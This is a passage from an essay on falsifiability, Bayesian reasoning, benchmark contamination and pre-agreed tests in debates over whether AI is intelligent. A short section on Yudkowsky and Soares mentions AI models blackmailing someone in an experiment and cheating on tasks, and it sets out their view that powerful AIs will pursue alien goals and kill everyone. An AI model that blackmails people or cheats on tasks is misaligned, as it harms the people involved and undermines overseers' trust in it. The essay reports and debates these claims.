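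Popper distinguished Adler's theory, which had never ruled anything out, from Marx's, which had made testable predictions that failed. Marx's followers then reinterpreted the theory and the evidence to make them agree. The skeptics whom Chen and colleagues describe are more like these Marxists. Their prediction that AI will fail at the next task is falsifiable, and it has often been false. If such skeptics exist, their fault is that they keep the same general belief through a series of failed predictions.

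In one respect, the skeptic's claims are easier to falsify than the believer's. A single machine can refute "no machine will ever prove an important theorem", but people can't refute "some machine will eventually be intelligent", however long they wait, unless the believer adds a date.

Popper thought unfalsifiable ideas could have value, and he expected much of what Freud and Adler said to prove important. According to The New York Review of Books, he admitted that parts of his own philosophy were also untestable, and said that such ideas could still be helpful and open to argument. Feser's claim that no program could be intelligent is an idea of this kind. Its unfalsifiability would become a fault if he also claimed that observations supported it. Someone who holds that flawless answers would prove nothing can't fairly cite a chatbot's mistakes as evidence for his view.

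### The invisible gardener

In 1950 the British philosopher Antony Flew asked whether a claim has any content if nothing could count against it. In *Theology & Falsification*, he tells a story about two explorers who find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds are growing.

1. One explorer says that a gardener must tend the plot, and the other says that there is no gardener. They keep watch and see nobody.
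2. The first explorer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electrified fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nobody cries out, the wire never moves and the dogs never bark.
3. The first explorer says that the gardener is also intangible, has no scent, makes no sound and doesn't feel electric shocks.
4. The second explorer asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

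Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". He reasoned that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a claim qualified until it rules nothing out no longer asserts anything. He was thinking of religious claims, such as the claim that God loves people as a father loves his children, which believers qualify when a child dies of cancer.

The claim that an LLM "only imitates reasoning" can become unfalsifiable in the same way. The table shows how an imaginary skeptic revises the claim after each result.

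| What the skeptic says | What the claim rules out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats answers from its training data | Helping to solve a problem that nobody had solved | Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| It recombines familiar patterns, so an unfamiliar setting will defeat it | Working out new games without instructions | GPT-6 Astra did this in ARC-AGI-3 |
| It produces answers without any intermediate steps inside | Internal states that represent a step, and that change the answer when researchers alter them | Researchers found such a step, from Dallas to Texas, in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
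| The steps inside are imitations too | Nothing | Nothing could count against it |

The claim stops ruling anything out in the last row, because by then the skeptic has said that neither the machine's behavior nor its inner workings would be any different if the reasoning were real. Her earlier claims did rule things out, and she could have stopped at a narrower one. For example, researchers could test the claim that LLMs take genuine steps when naming state capitals but not when diagnosing patients.

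She could also make the last version testable by saying what a genuine step would do that an imitation wouldn't, such as carry over to a new kind of problem. Or she could offer a philosophical argument like Searle's, in which case experiments couldn't test her claim, but it would still be open to criticism.

Law (2023), in *Antony Flew on Religious Language*, thinks that Flew's conclusion goes too far. Some creationists would go on believing that the universe is about 6,000 years old whatever the evidence. They explain the order of fossils by saying that Noah's flood buried simple sea creatures first and people last, because people were clever enough to escape for longer. Flew would have to say that these creationists assert nothing. Law argues that they plainly do assert something, since they use their theory to explain things and everyone can understand the explanations, and that the fault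 is in how they defend the theory.

Law's objection separates two faults that critics of skeptics tend to confuse. Someone who insists, without checking, that every correct answer was in the training data is behaving like the creationists. His claim can still be tested, and the Riemann proof is strong evidence that it is false. The skeptic in the last row may be much more open-minded than he is, but no evidence could count against her position.

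### Outlooks that evidence can't settle

Another Oxford philosopher, R. M. Hare, accepted Flew's argument but thought that some of our most important convictions aren't assertions. In his contribution to Flew, Hare and Mitchell (1971), *Theology & Falsification*, he imagines a lunatic who is convinced that all dons, the teachers at Oxford, want to murder him. When his friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, he replies that their kindness only shows how cunning they are.

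In Hare's example, a lunatic is convinced that all dons want to murder him. Nothing the dons do will count against his view, so by Flew's test he asserts nothing. Yet he clearly differs from people who don't fear dons. Hare called such a basic outlook a *blik* and said that sane people have them too. Hare trusted the steering of his car, but no number of safe journeys could prove that the steel wouldn't break on the next one. Someone with the opposite blik would never get into a car.

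According to Law, the theologian John Hick objected that Hare had no way to tell sane bliks from insane ones. If we can say the lunatic is wrong about dons, we must have evidence against his belief, and then it isn't a blik. Hare's steering example has a similar weakness, because he treats evidence that falls short of proof as no evidence. A thousand safe journeys can't rule out a failure on the next one, but they make it less likely.

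Some attitudes to machine minds resemble bliks. Turing's polite convention that other people think may be one, since hardly anyone tests other people before adopting it. A refusal to extend the convention to any machine may be another. Two people could agree on every word of a conversation with a chatbot, yet one might feel bad about being rude to it while the other found that guilt absurd.

Most positions in the AI debate aren't bliks, because the people who hold them give reasons. Maudlin, for instance, disagrees with Grzankowski and colleagues about how much a machine's origin matters, and critics can weigh the arguments on each side. Claims about what machines can do are even further from bliks, since the machines' results count for or against them.

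Basil Mitchell, the third contributor, described an attitude that fits some AI skeptics better. In his example, a partisan in an occupied country meets a stranger who says he secretly leads the resistance. The stranger so impresses the partisan that he promises to trust him. Later the stranger sometimes helps the resistance and sometimes appears in police uniform, handing its members over to the enemy. The partisan keeps trusting him but admits that the arrests count against his belief. Mitchell thought this could be reasonable for a while, though nobody could say in advance for how long. It would depend on how good the partisan's original reasons were and on whether he took the contrary evidence seriously or dismissed it.

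Marcus behaves more like the partisan than like Hare's lunatic. He still denies that AGI has arrived, but he has conceded points about the Riemann proof and Astra. Unlike the partisan, he has also said what would count as strong evidence against his view.

### Which assumption to blame

Popper's account makes refutation sound simpler than it is. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no theory makes a prediction by itself. Scientists also need *auxiliary assumptions*, for example about how their instruments work. If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together predict an observation O, and O doesn't happen, the logic is:

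(T and A) → O; not O; therefore not (T and A)

When a prediction fails, something in the combination of theory and assumptions behind it is false, but the failure doesn't show which part. Duhem concluded that no single experiment could decide between two theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses his example, an experiment showing that light travels faster in air than in water. Physicists took this to refute the theory that light consists of particles. Duhem replied that it refuted only the combination of that theory with particular assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

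W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He wrote that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. Someone who is sure that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none when he goes there, could decide that he is hallucinating.

Anyone in the AI debate can save a theory when its prediction fails. Suppose a skeptic claims that LLMs can't solve problems unlike those in their training data. To predict that a model will fail a particular test, she must also assume that the problems are new to it, that nobody gave it the main idea and that the scoring is correct. If the model passes, she can give up one of these assumptions and keep her claim. A believer can do the same when a model fails, by blaming the wording of the prompt or the software around the model.

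People are often right to blame the test, as with the programming problems that GPT-4 had probably seen in training and Apple's river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Philosophers have sometimes inferred from Duhem's point that evidence can't settle scientific disputes, but Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that this confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. A skeptic can always say that the answers leaked into the training data, but whether that is reasonable depends on what she finds when she checks.

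Astronomers twice tried to rescue Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from the path the theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

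### Revisions that predict something new

Proposing Vulcan was reasonable because astronomers could look for it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his account of science on this kind of testability. He thought Popper had underestimated how stubborn good scientists are. When Newton published his theory, it was common knowledge that it couldn't properly explain the motion of the moon, but physicists kept it anyway. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, therefore proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a *research program*.

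In Lakatos's account, a research program has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters won't give up, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. A program is *progressive* if the revisions lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet. A program is *degenerating* if its supporters only invent explanations for what has already happened. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction after the event.

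In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 applies Lakatos's framework to Chollet's ARC tests and calls them progressive. The hard core is Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The protective belt includes the assumption that a particular set of puzzles measures this efficiency. After OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first set, Chollet kept the definition and changed the puzzles. Models later scored high on the first two versions. Someone who took those scores as proof of general ability would not have expected the best models to score below 1% on the third. The blogger compares each new test to calculating where Neptune should be.

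The comparison with Neptune is a little generous to ARC. Astronomers had no control over where Neptune was, whereas ARC's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so predicting that current models will fail them is not very risky. The designers took a bigger risk in expecting people to stay more efficient than machines, and Astra's result with the Provider Adapter harness went against that within six months. *Summits and Goalposts*, which gives scores below 1% for the best models on the third version of ARC, doesn't take that result into account.

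One failed expectation doesn't make a research program degenerating in Lakatos's sense. The program would degenerate if the next version of ARC simply collected tasks that Astra can't yet do. To avoid this, the designers would have to explain beforehand why a system that learns inefficiently should fail those tasks in particular.

For contrast, imagine a critic of AI mathematics. When a model reaches gold-medal standard at an olympiad, he says the problems resemble those from earlier contests. When models solve open problems, he says the problems were obscure. When Claude and Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, he says a computer checked every step for them. Each remark may be partly true, but he makes it only after the success it explains away, and he never says what to expect next.

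Serious skeptics have made some of the same remarks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues made the point about obscurity, and Marcus, one of those colleagues, made the point about computer checking. The difference is whether the speaker accepts what the remark implies. If AI could solve open problems only because they were obscure, it should have failed at famous ones, and the Riemann proof has refuted that. Marcus concluded from his point that the method may not work in business or biology, where no program can check an answer. Biologists will be able to tell if he is wrong.

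Lakatos also advised patience, because a new research program may need decades before its predictions succeed. He thought it was honest to stick with a degenerating program as long as its supporters kept a public record of its failures. By that standard, a skeptic can hold out for a long time if she continues to acknowledge what she said in 2022.

### The same tests for believers

Believers in AI also have ways to defend their position against unfavorable evidence. One is to say that more scale will fix a mistake, meaning that a larger model with more training data and computing power won't make it. This can be a good scientific claim. Borchmann (2025) notes in *Language Models Model Language* that the performance of LLMs improves smoothly as developers add training data, and researchers have used such regularities to predict how well larger models will predict text. Scott Alexander bet that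 image generators would improve by a set date, and won.

The claim that scale will produce intelligence can't be proven wrong if it doesn't specify an amount or a date, because someone can always propose a model ten times larger. Believers can also protect the claim by broadening what "scale" means. Someone who predicted that larger models alone would solve the 2019 ARC puzzles must admit that he has changed his prediction if he counts the later success of models that reason step by step.

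Another common defense is that the model was prompted badly. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the software around its model on ARC-AGI-3. As Lakatos would ask, it named two settings, changed them and reported that the score tripled. The defense is bad when someone just says that a better prompt must exist, or keeps rewording a question until the model gets it right. A model that guesses at a yes-or-no question, with an independent guess for each of five wordings, has a 1 − 0.5⁵ chance of getting at least one right, or about 97%. A fair tester would choose the wording on one set of questions and then test the model with it on another.

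Forecasts of AGI are falsifiable if they include a date. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and by 1985 he was plainly wrong. Revising a date before it arrives isn't a fault if the revision reflects new evidence, but a forecaster deserves suspicion if he always says that AGI is a few years away and never mentions his previous date. Revisions don't always push the date back. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2061, and in the 2023 survey that date was 2047.

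A forecaster can also keep a predicted date from being wrong by weakening the definition of AGI. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes Helen Toner as saying that today's best systems have passed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. A prediction of "AGI by 2027" that doesn't specify a definition will probably come true on one and fail on another.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who once offered a bet against rapid AI progress, have since accused some believers in powerful AI of holding an unfalsifiable theory. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have alien goals, and that sufficiently powerful ones will kill everyone while pursuing them.

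Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about the AIs that people already use. They don't demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as support when a model blackmails someone in an experiment, but they call good behavior weak evidence because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss a coworker's homemade cookies in the same way, since he might be planning to poison everyone.

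The charge has some force, because a theory about present training methods should have implications for present models. But Yudkowsky and Soares would be proved wrong if someone built a superintelligence with these methods and people lived happily alongside it. If they are right, however, that test would kill everyone, so its result would come too late to be useful. The cookie analogy is also weaker than it looks, because nobody trained the colleague to seem generous. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that a sound argument about future systems doesn't become invalid because nobody has yet observed what it describes.

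Barnett and colleagues say that the bad behavior on Yudkowsky and Soares' list, such as antisemitic ranting and cheating on tasks, fits "human drives" better than alien ones. But people have done almost every bad thing imaginable, so a theory of human drives also rules out very little unless Barnett and colleagues say which behavior would count as alien.

### Explaining the doubters

When an argument about evidence stalls, each side tends to start explaining the other's psychology. VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* says that the public has fallen into "a collective state of AI denial". The article argues that denial is the first stage of grief, and that people are grieving because humans may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy". Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* calls AI a "Copernican Trauma" in the making. AI may show that intelligence isn't unique to people,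 much as Copernicus showed that the earth isn't the center of the universe.

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk finds denial in much of the press, including articles that portray chatbots as unable to do basic tasks. He compares one writer to a nineteenth-century priest who denounces the railways and boasts that he has never ridden on one.

Borchmann suspects that linguists who criticize LLMs have a professional interest in doing so. He argues that when they say LLMs lack "deep structure" or access to meaning, they are applying their own disputed theories, and defending those theories more than assessing LLMs. Emily Bender, one of the linguists he criticizes, denies in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that opponents of AI are afraid, badly informed or engaged in wishful thinking. She points out that Louis Rosenberg, who wrote the article *The rise of AI denialism*,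 runs an AI company. Borchmann also works for one, the data company Snowflake.

Motives probably influence skeptics' views. People with a career or a reputation invested in a view give it up less easily, and experiments on the AI effect suggest that reading about AI changes which traits people consider essential to being human. But a theory can be true even if linguists have a professional interest in it, so finding out whether LLMs lack deep structure requires examining LLMs.

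In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens replies to Rosenberg by distinguishing *denialism*, the rejection of established facts, from ordinary denial. He says that Rosenberg conflates the two without naming anyone who rejects an established fact. Stevens would count "AI systems never improve" as denialism, but not the doubts that most critics raise. He has a motive too, since his publisher raises money to defend "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", but that doesn't make him wrong about Rosenberg.

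The theory that AI skeptics are grieving is itself hard to falsify. Its proponents can interpret calm argument as denial, a lost temper as anger, a concession that AI is good at some things as bargaining, and agreement as acceptance. Popper had encountered this kind of explanation in Vienna, where Marxists attributed doubt to class interest and Freudians attributed it to repression. A testable version would predict who doubts. For example, it might predict that people whose work AI threatens most will rate its abilities lower than equally well-informed people whose work is safe.

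Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word. Most people can't inspect how a company trained its model, so they have reason to discount what its executives say about it, and equally what a rival says. They have much less reason to discount a claim they can check themselves. C. S. Lewis used the term "Bulverism" for explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his mother tell his father, "You say that because you are a man."

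## How should one weigh evidence when a standard seems impossible to meet?

Setting aside an opponent's motives still leaves the problem of how much a particular result should count. *Bayes' rule*, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives an answer. It is a formula for the probability someone should assign to a claim H after observing E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)]

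P(H), the *prior*, is how probable the claim seemed before the observation. P(E | H) is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, and P(E | not H) is how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a skeptic gives a prior of 0.2 to the claim that a model can solve new problems in general, not just problems like those in its training data. She thinks a model with this ability would pass a particular test 80% of the time. She also has to estimate how often a model without the ability would pass. She says 40% for a public test whose answers have been online for years, because the model could remember many of them, and 5% for a new, unpublished test.

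The calculation is easier to follow with 100 imaginary models, of which 20 have the ability and 80 don't.

| Test | Passes among the 20 | Passes among the 80 | Probability of the ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 16 | 32 | 16/48 = 0.33 | 4/52 = 0.08 |
| Private | 16 | 4 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

After the model passes the public test, the skeptic still thinks it probably lacks the ability, and she asks for a private test. Her standard has stayed the same, though an onlooker may think she is moving the goalposts.

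The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a pass on the public test and 0.8/0.05 = 16 for a pass on the private one. In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so a pass on the private test turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

These numbers are invented, and a believer might choose different ones. But writing them down shows where the two people disagree. If they disagree about the 40%, they can find out how much models memorize.

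### When no result can move someone

A prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving any claim a probability of 0 or 1 unless it is a matter of logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

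Even a tiny prior is very different from zero. Someone who starts at one in a million would reach about 51% after the model passed five independent private tests, since each pass multiplies the odds by 16 and 16⁵ is slightly more than a million.

Feser might claim Lindley's exception, because he presents his view as a conceptual truth. But philosophers have often felt certain of arguments that turned out to have a false premise, so a little doubt seems wise even about claims like his.

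Test results can't change Searle's position, for a different reason. If a program that understands would behave exactly like one that doesn't, every test has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a skeptic who starts with a 0.3 probability that a program understands stays at 0.3. A believer who accepts this premise can't cite test results as evidence either.

### What the other result would have meant

Before the private test, the skeptic in the example expects a pass with probability 0.2 and a failure with probability 0.8. Her average confidence afterward will be

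0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

which is where she started. The same holds for any test and any numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this *conservation of expected evidence*. It means that anyone who would count a failure as evidence against a claim must count a success as evidence for it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee complained that a bad life was taken as proof of an accused woman's guilt, and so was a good life, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Someone who followed a single trial would have heard only half of this reasoning and might have found it plausible. People who listen to AI skeptics or believers are in the same position, because they hear only how the speaker interprets the result that actually occurred.

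The two possible changes don't have to be the same size. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a short guide to the idea, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction balances a large chance of weak evidence in the other. Suppose models with the ability pass an easy test 98% of the time and models without it pass 80% of the time. A pass would raise the skeptic's probability only from 0.2 to 0.23, while a failure would lower it to 0.02. She can then fairly say that passing means little and failing would mean a lot, which is roughly how Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard benchmarks. But she must also have expected the model to pass, with a probability of about 84% in this case. A skeptic who confidently predicted a failure, and would have treated it as strong evidence, can't treat the pass as unimportant.

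She might instead say after the pass that the test was worthless, meaning that models pass it equally often with or without the ability. But then they also fail it equally often, so a failure would not have been evidence that the ability was missing. Anyone who now dismisses ARC-AGI-3 for this reason should stop citing the scores below 1% from March 2026. Similarly, a believer who calls a test worthless when his favorite model fails it can't count the next model's pass as evidence.

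### Several weak tests

A skeptic who has no private test could use several public ones. If a pass on each of four independent tests has a likelihood ratio of 2, four passes have a combined ratio of 2⁴ = 16, which raises her probability to 0.8, just as one private pass would. The tests are independent if, among models that lack the ability, those that pass one test are no more likely to pass the others, and the same is true among models that have it.

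A shared flaw breaks this independence. If the training data contained the answers to all four tests, whatever let the model pass the first would let it pass the rest. In the extreme case, where the four results always agree, the last three passes add no evidence and she should stay at 0.33.

Something close to this happened with ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined it and three other base models, which are LLMs before their developers train them to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE then wrote other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in its input. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of a set of programming problems, 85% of a set of science questions and 80% of a set of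 school arithmetic problems.

When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The adjustment is harsh, since a model may also be able to solve a problem it has memorized. Still, anyone who counted ERNIE's scores on those three sets as three separate pieces of evidence would have been badly misled. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points, so the same suspicion was mostly wrong about that model.

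### Measuring contamination

Researchers can test how far contamination explains a score. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried three methods on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

1. They searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences as well as the correct answer. By this rule, 13.8% were contaminated.
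2. They reworded about 100 other questions. When the new version described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.
3. They hid a wrong answer option, or a word of the question, and asked the models to supply it. On average, models did well enough on at least one of these tasks to flag 72.5% of the questions as memorized.

The gap between 13.8% and 72.5% suggests that the methods measure different things. A question can be on the web without being in the training data. The 72.5% figure is probably much too high, because the study compares the models with someone who picks words at random, and LLMs are very good at guessing a missing word from its context. The study also estimates that contamination adds about four percentage points to accuracy, but it calculates this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed 0.4.

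The rewording experiment has different problems. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only model that did no worse on either kind. Rewording can also make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, dealt with that problem by checking their method on models whose training history they knew. Other researchers had trained some of these models on the test questions and some only on legitimate practice questions. Xiao and Cheng measured how much better each model did on the original wording than on a paraphrase, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. The remaining difference was about 19 percentage points for models trained on the test and about −1 for those trained on practice questions. On one of the four benchmarks, even clean models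 did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases. Reddy M and Karmakar had no clean model for comparison, so harder wording could explain some or all of their 7-point drop.

Xiao and Cheng then looked at 47 public models and found that paraphrasing the questions hardly changed their ranking (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order). But these models were from the Llama 3 generation or older, and ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that rankings of newer models can be less robust.

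Paraphrasing doesn't remove the doubt completely, because a model that copes well with new wording may still be remembering something. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created programming tasks whose answers depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. He trained two versions of each model, gave each version the facts for half the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Seeing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when he reworded the task.

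### The burden of proof

In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argues that AI systems show all the signs of intelligence, so the burden of proof is on skeptics who say these systems don't understand. He says individual mistakes "prove nothing", since very intelligent people also make them. Voltaire, for example, ridiculed the idea that fossils were the remains of ancient animals and said travelers had dropped the shells. Meyer asks skeptics for an experiment with well-defined criteria that people meet and AI doesn't.

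His request is reasonable, and ARC-AGI-3 met it for about six months. But Meyer's defense of Voltaire could excuse almost any failure, and he doesn't say how large a failure would make him give up his view. He also counts it as a sign of intelligence when chatbots translate a simple sentence correctly and explain the grammar. If so, getting this wrong must be at least slight evidence against intelligence.

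The idea of a burden of proof comes largely from the courts. Prosecutors have to prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, not because most defendants are innocent. Bayes' rule has no burden of proof, only priors and likelihood ratios. A skeptic could write "AI isn't intelligent, prove me wrong" with as much right as Meyer.

A burden of proof makes more sense when someone wants to act on a claim. A company that sells a diagnostic system to hospitals should have to show that the system works, because patients will suffer if it doesn't. The company is also in the best position to check its training data for contamination.

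Skeptics sometimes reply with a saying that the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule supports this if "extraordinary" means that the claim has a low prior. Raising the probability of a claim from 0.2 to 0.8 takes a likelihood ratio of 16, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.8 takes a ratio of 396. But the evidence needn't be spectacular, since three independent passes on ordinary private tests would raise the probability from 0.01 to about 0.98.

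Whether machine intelligence still deserves a very low prior is debatable. In 1950 no machine had done anything like what LLMs now do. A skeptic who returns to the 1950 prior for each new model ignores everything learned from the earlier ones. A believer makes the opposite mistake if he counts the Riemann proof twice, first to raise his prior and then as new evidence.

### Agreeing on the test first

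Skeptics and believers can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a test before anyone knows the result. The test has to be specified in detail, as the First Proof project showed. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. AI systems collectively solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. But the organizers had no formal grading process, and some solutions were nearly impossible to check. In some cases they also couldn't tell how much mathematicians had helped the AI systems.

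The organizers fixed the rules beforehand for the next round in June, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written which. A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. This rule still left some room for judgment. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" because some answers were borderline.

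First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on 14 October. This time a wrong answer cost points, so systems had a reason to leave a question blank when they couldn't solve it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of problems each system passed:

| System | Problems passed, out of ten |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines models from several companies | 9 |
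| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean, an academic system | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | 3 |
| Humanize, built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3 | 0 |

*From Solvers to Research* warns against combining these results with June's because both the problems and the scoring changed. The scores also measure whole systems, not just the models inside them. For example, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra as one of MerLean's models, yet MerLean passed on fewer problems than Astra did alone.

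These rounds are the closest real counterpart to the private test in the worked example, because the systems could not have memorized unpublished solutions. They could still borrow from similar published work, as three systems did in June when they solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a related one. The tests also covered only problems that people had already solved in a few pages, and the organizers say they don't yet know how to test whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures.

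A sealed test also counts failures, which company announcements often leave out. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying the company had also tried other major problems without success. Ten successes in 15 attempts would be much better evidence of general ability than ten in 500. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers.

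### Bets and joint studies

A good bet needs a claim that both sides interpret the same way, a deadline, a rule for unclear cases, and a judge neither side controls. Marcus and Brundage's bet has most of these. Alexander's bet about image generators had no independent judge, and he declared victory too soon.

Even a well-designed bet may not change the loser's mind. In 1870 John Hampden, who believed that the earth is flat, bet £500 that nobody could show that the surface of a body of water curves. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted. He placed markers at equal heights above a straight six-mile stretch of canal, and through a telescope the middle one appeared higher than the far one, as it should on a round earth. The judge, magazine editor John Henry Walsh, decided for Wallace. Hampden called the result a fraud and harassed Wallace for years. He later recovered his stake in court,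 because English law didn't enforce bets.

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and try to agree in advance on what each result would mean. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organized one with 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but neither group moved far toward the other during the study. To reach 20%, the skeptics would need evidence about 208 times as likely if AI will cause such a catastrophe as if it won't, and few single events within a few years could provide that.

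In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and some "superforecasters" with outstanding records of prediction. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups mostly failed to converge, even though there were prizes for accuracy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they had done about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so their short-term record gave little reason to trust one group over the other. The participants were arguing about risk, but people who argue about intelligence may run into the same difficulty.

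How useful each method is depends on the skeptic's objection:

| Method | Performance objection | Mechanism objection | In-principle objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Prevent either side from reinterpreting the result | Help only if the skeptic first describes the right kind of process | Can only put on record that no result would count |
| Sealed tests | Show what a system can do without memorized answers | Exclude memorized answers, but not other shortcuts | No help |
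| Bets with a named judge | Settle narrow claims by a date | Possible, if the judge can interpret evidence from inside the model | No observation to bet on |
| Adversarial collaboration | Finds tasks that both sides consider fair | Probably the best method, since skeptics can help design the controls | Can clarify the arguments, but no experiment will decide between them |

### Decisions that don't depend on the word

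Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would previously have taken weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he now feels more like the conductor than the whole orchestra. He could decide whether to work this way without knowing whether the model was intelligent, but he needed to know what it gets right in his field and how long its answers take to check.

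Suppose a correct proof from a model saves a mathematician ten days, and checking any proof takes her three days. If the model is right 70% of the time, she saves an average of 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 days per attempt. She comes out ahead as long as it is right more than 30% of the time, and Searle and Chen could have agreed on this calculation.

Saha expects some academics to remain skeptical to the end, like John Henry, the American folk hero who worked himself to death competing with a steam drill. But John Henry never denied that the machine could drill. Someone can likewise refuse to use AI, or regret what it does to her profession, and still judge its abilities accurately.

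People who assign very different probabilities can also agree on what to do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if a model has some dangerous ability. The precaution is worth paying for if the probability of that ability is above 10%, so someone who puts it at 33% and someone who puts it at 80% should both pay.

Some decisions depend heavily on how a system works. A hospital that buys a program for classifying skin lesions needs to know that it doesn't rely on rulers in photos, as the program Mitchell described did, because such a program will fail in clinics where doctors don't use them. The staff can find this out even if they disagree about whether the program is intelligent.
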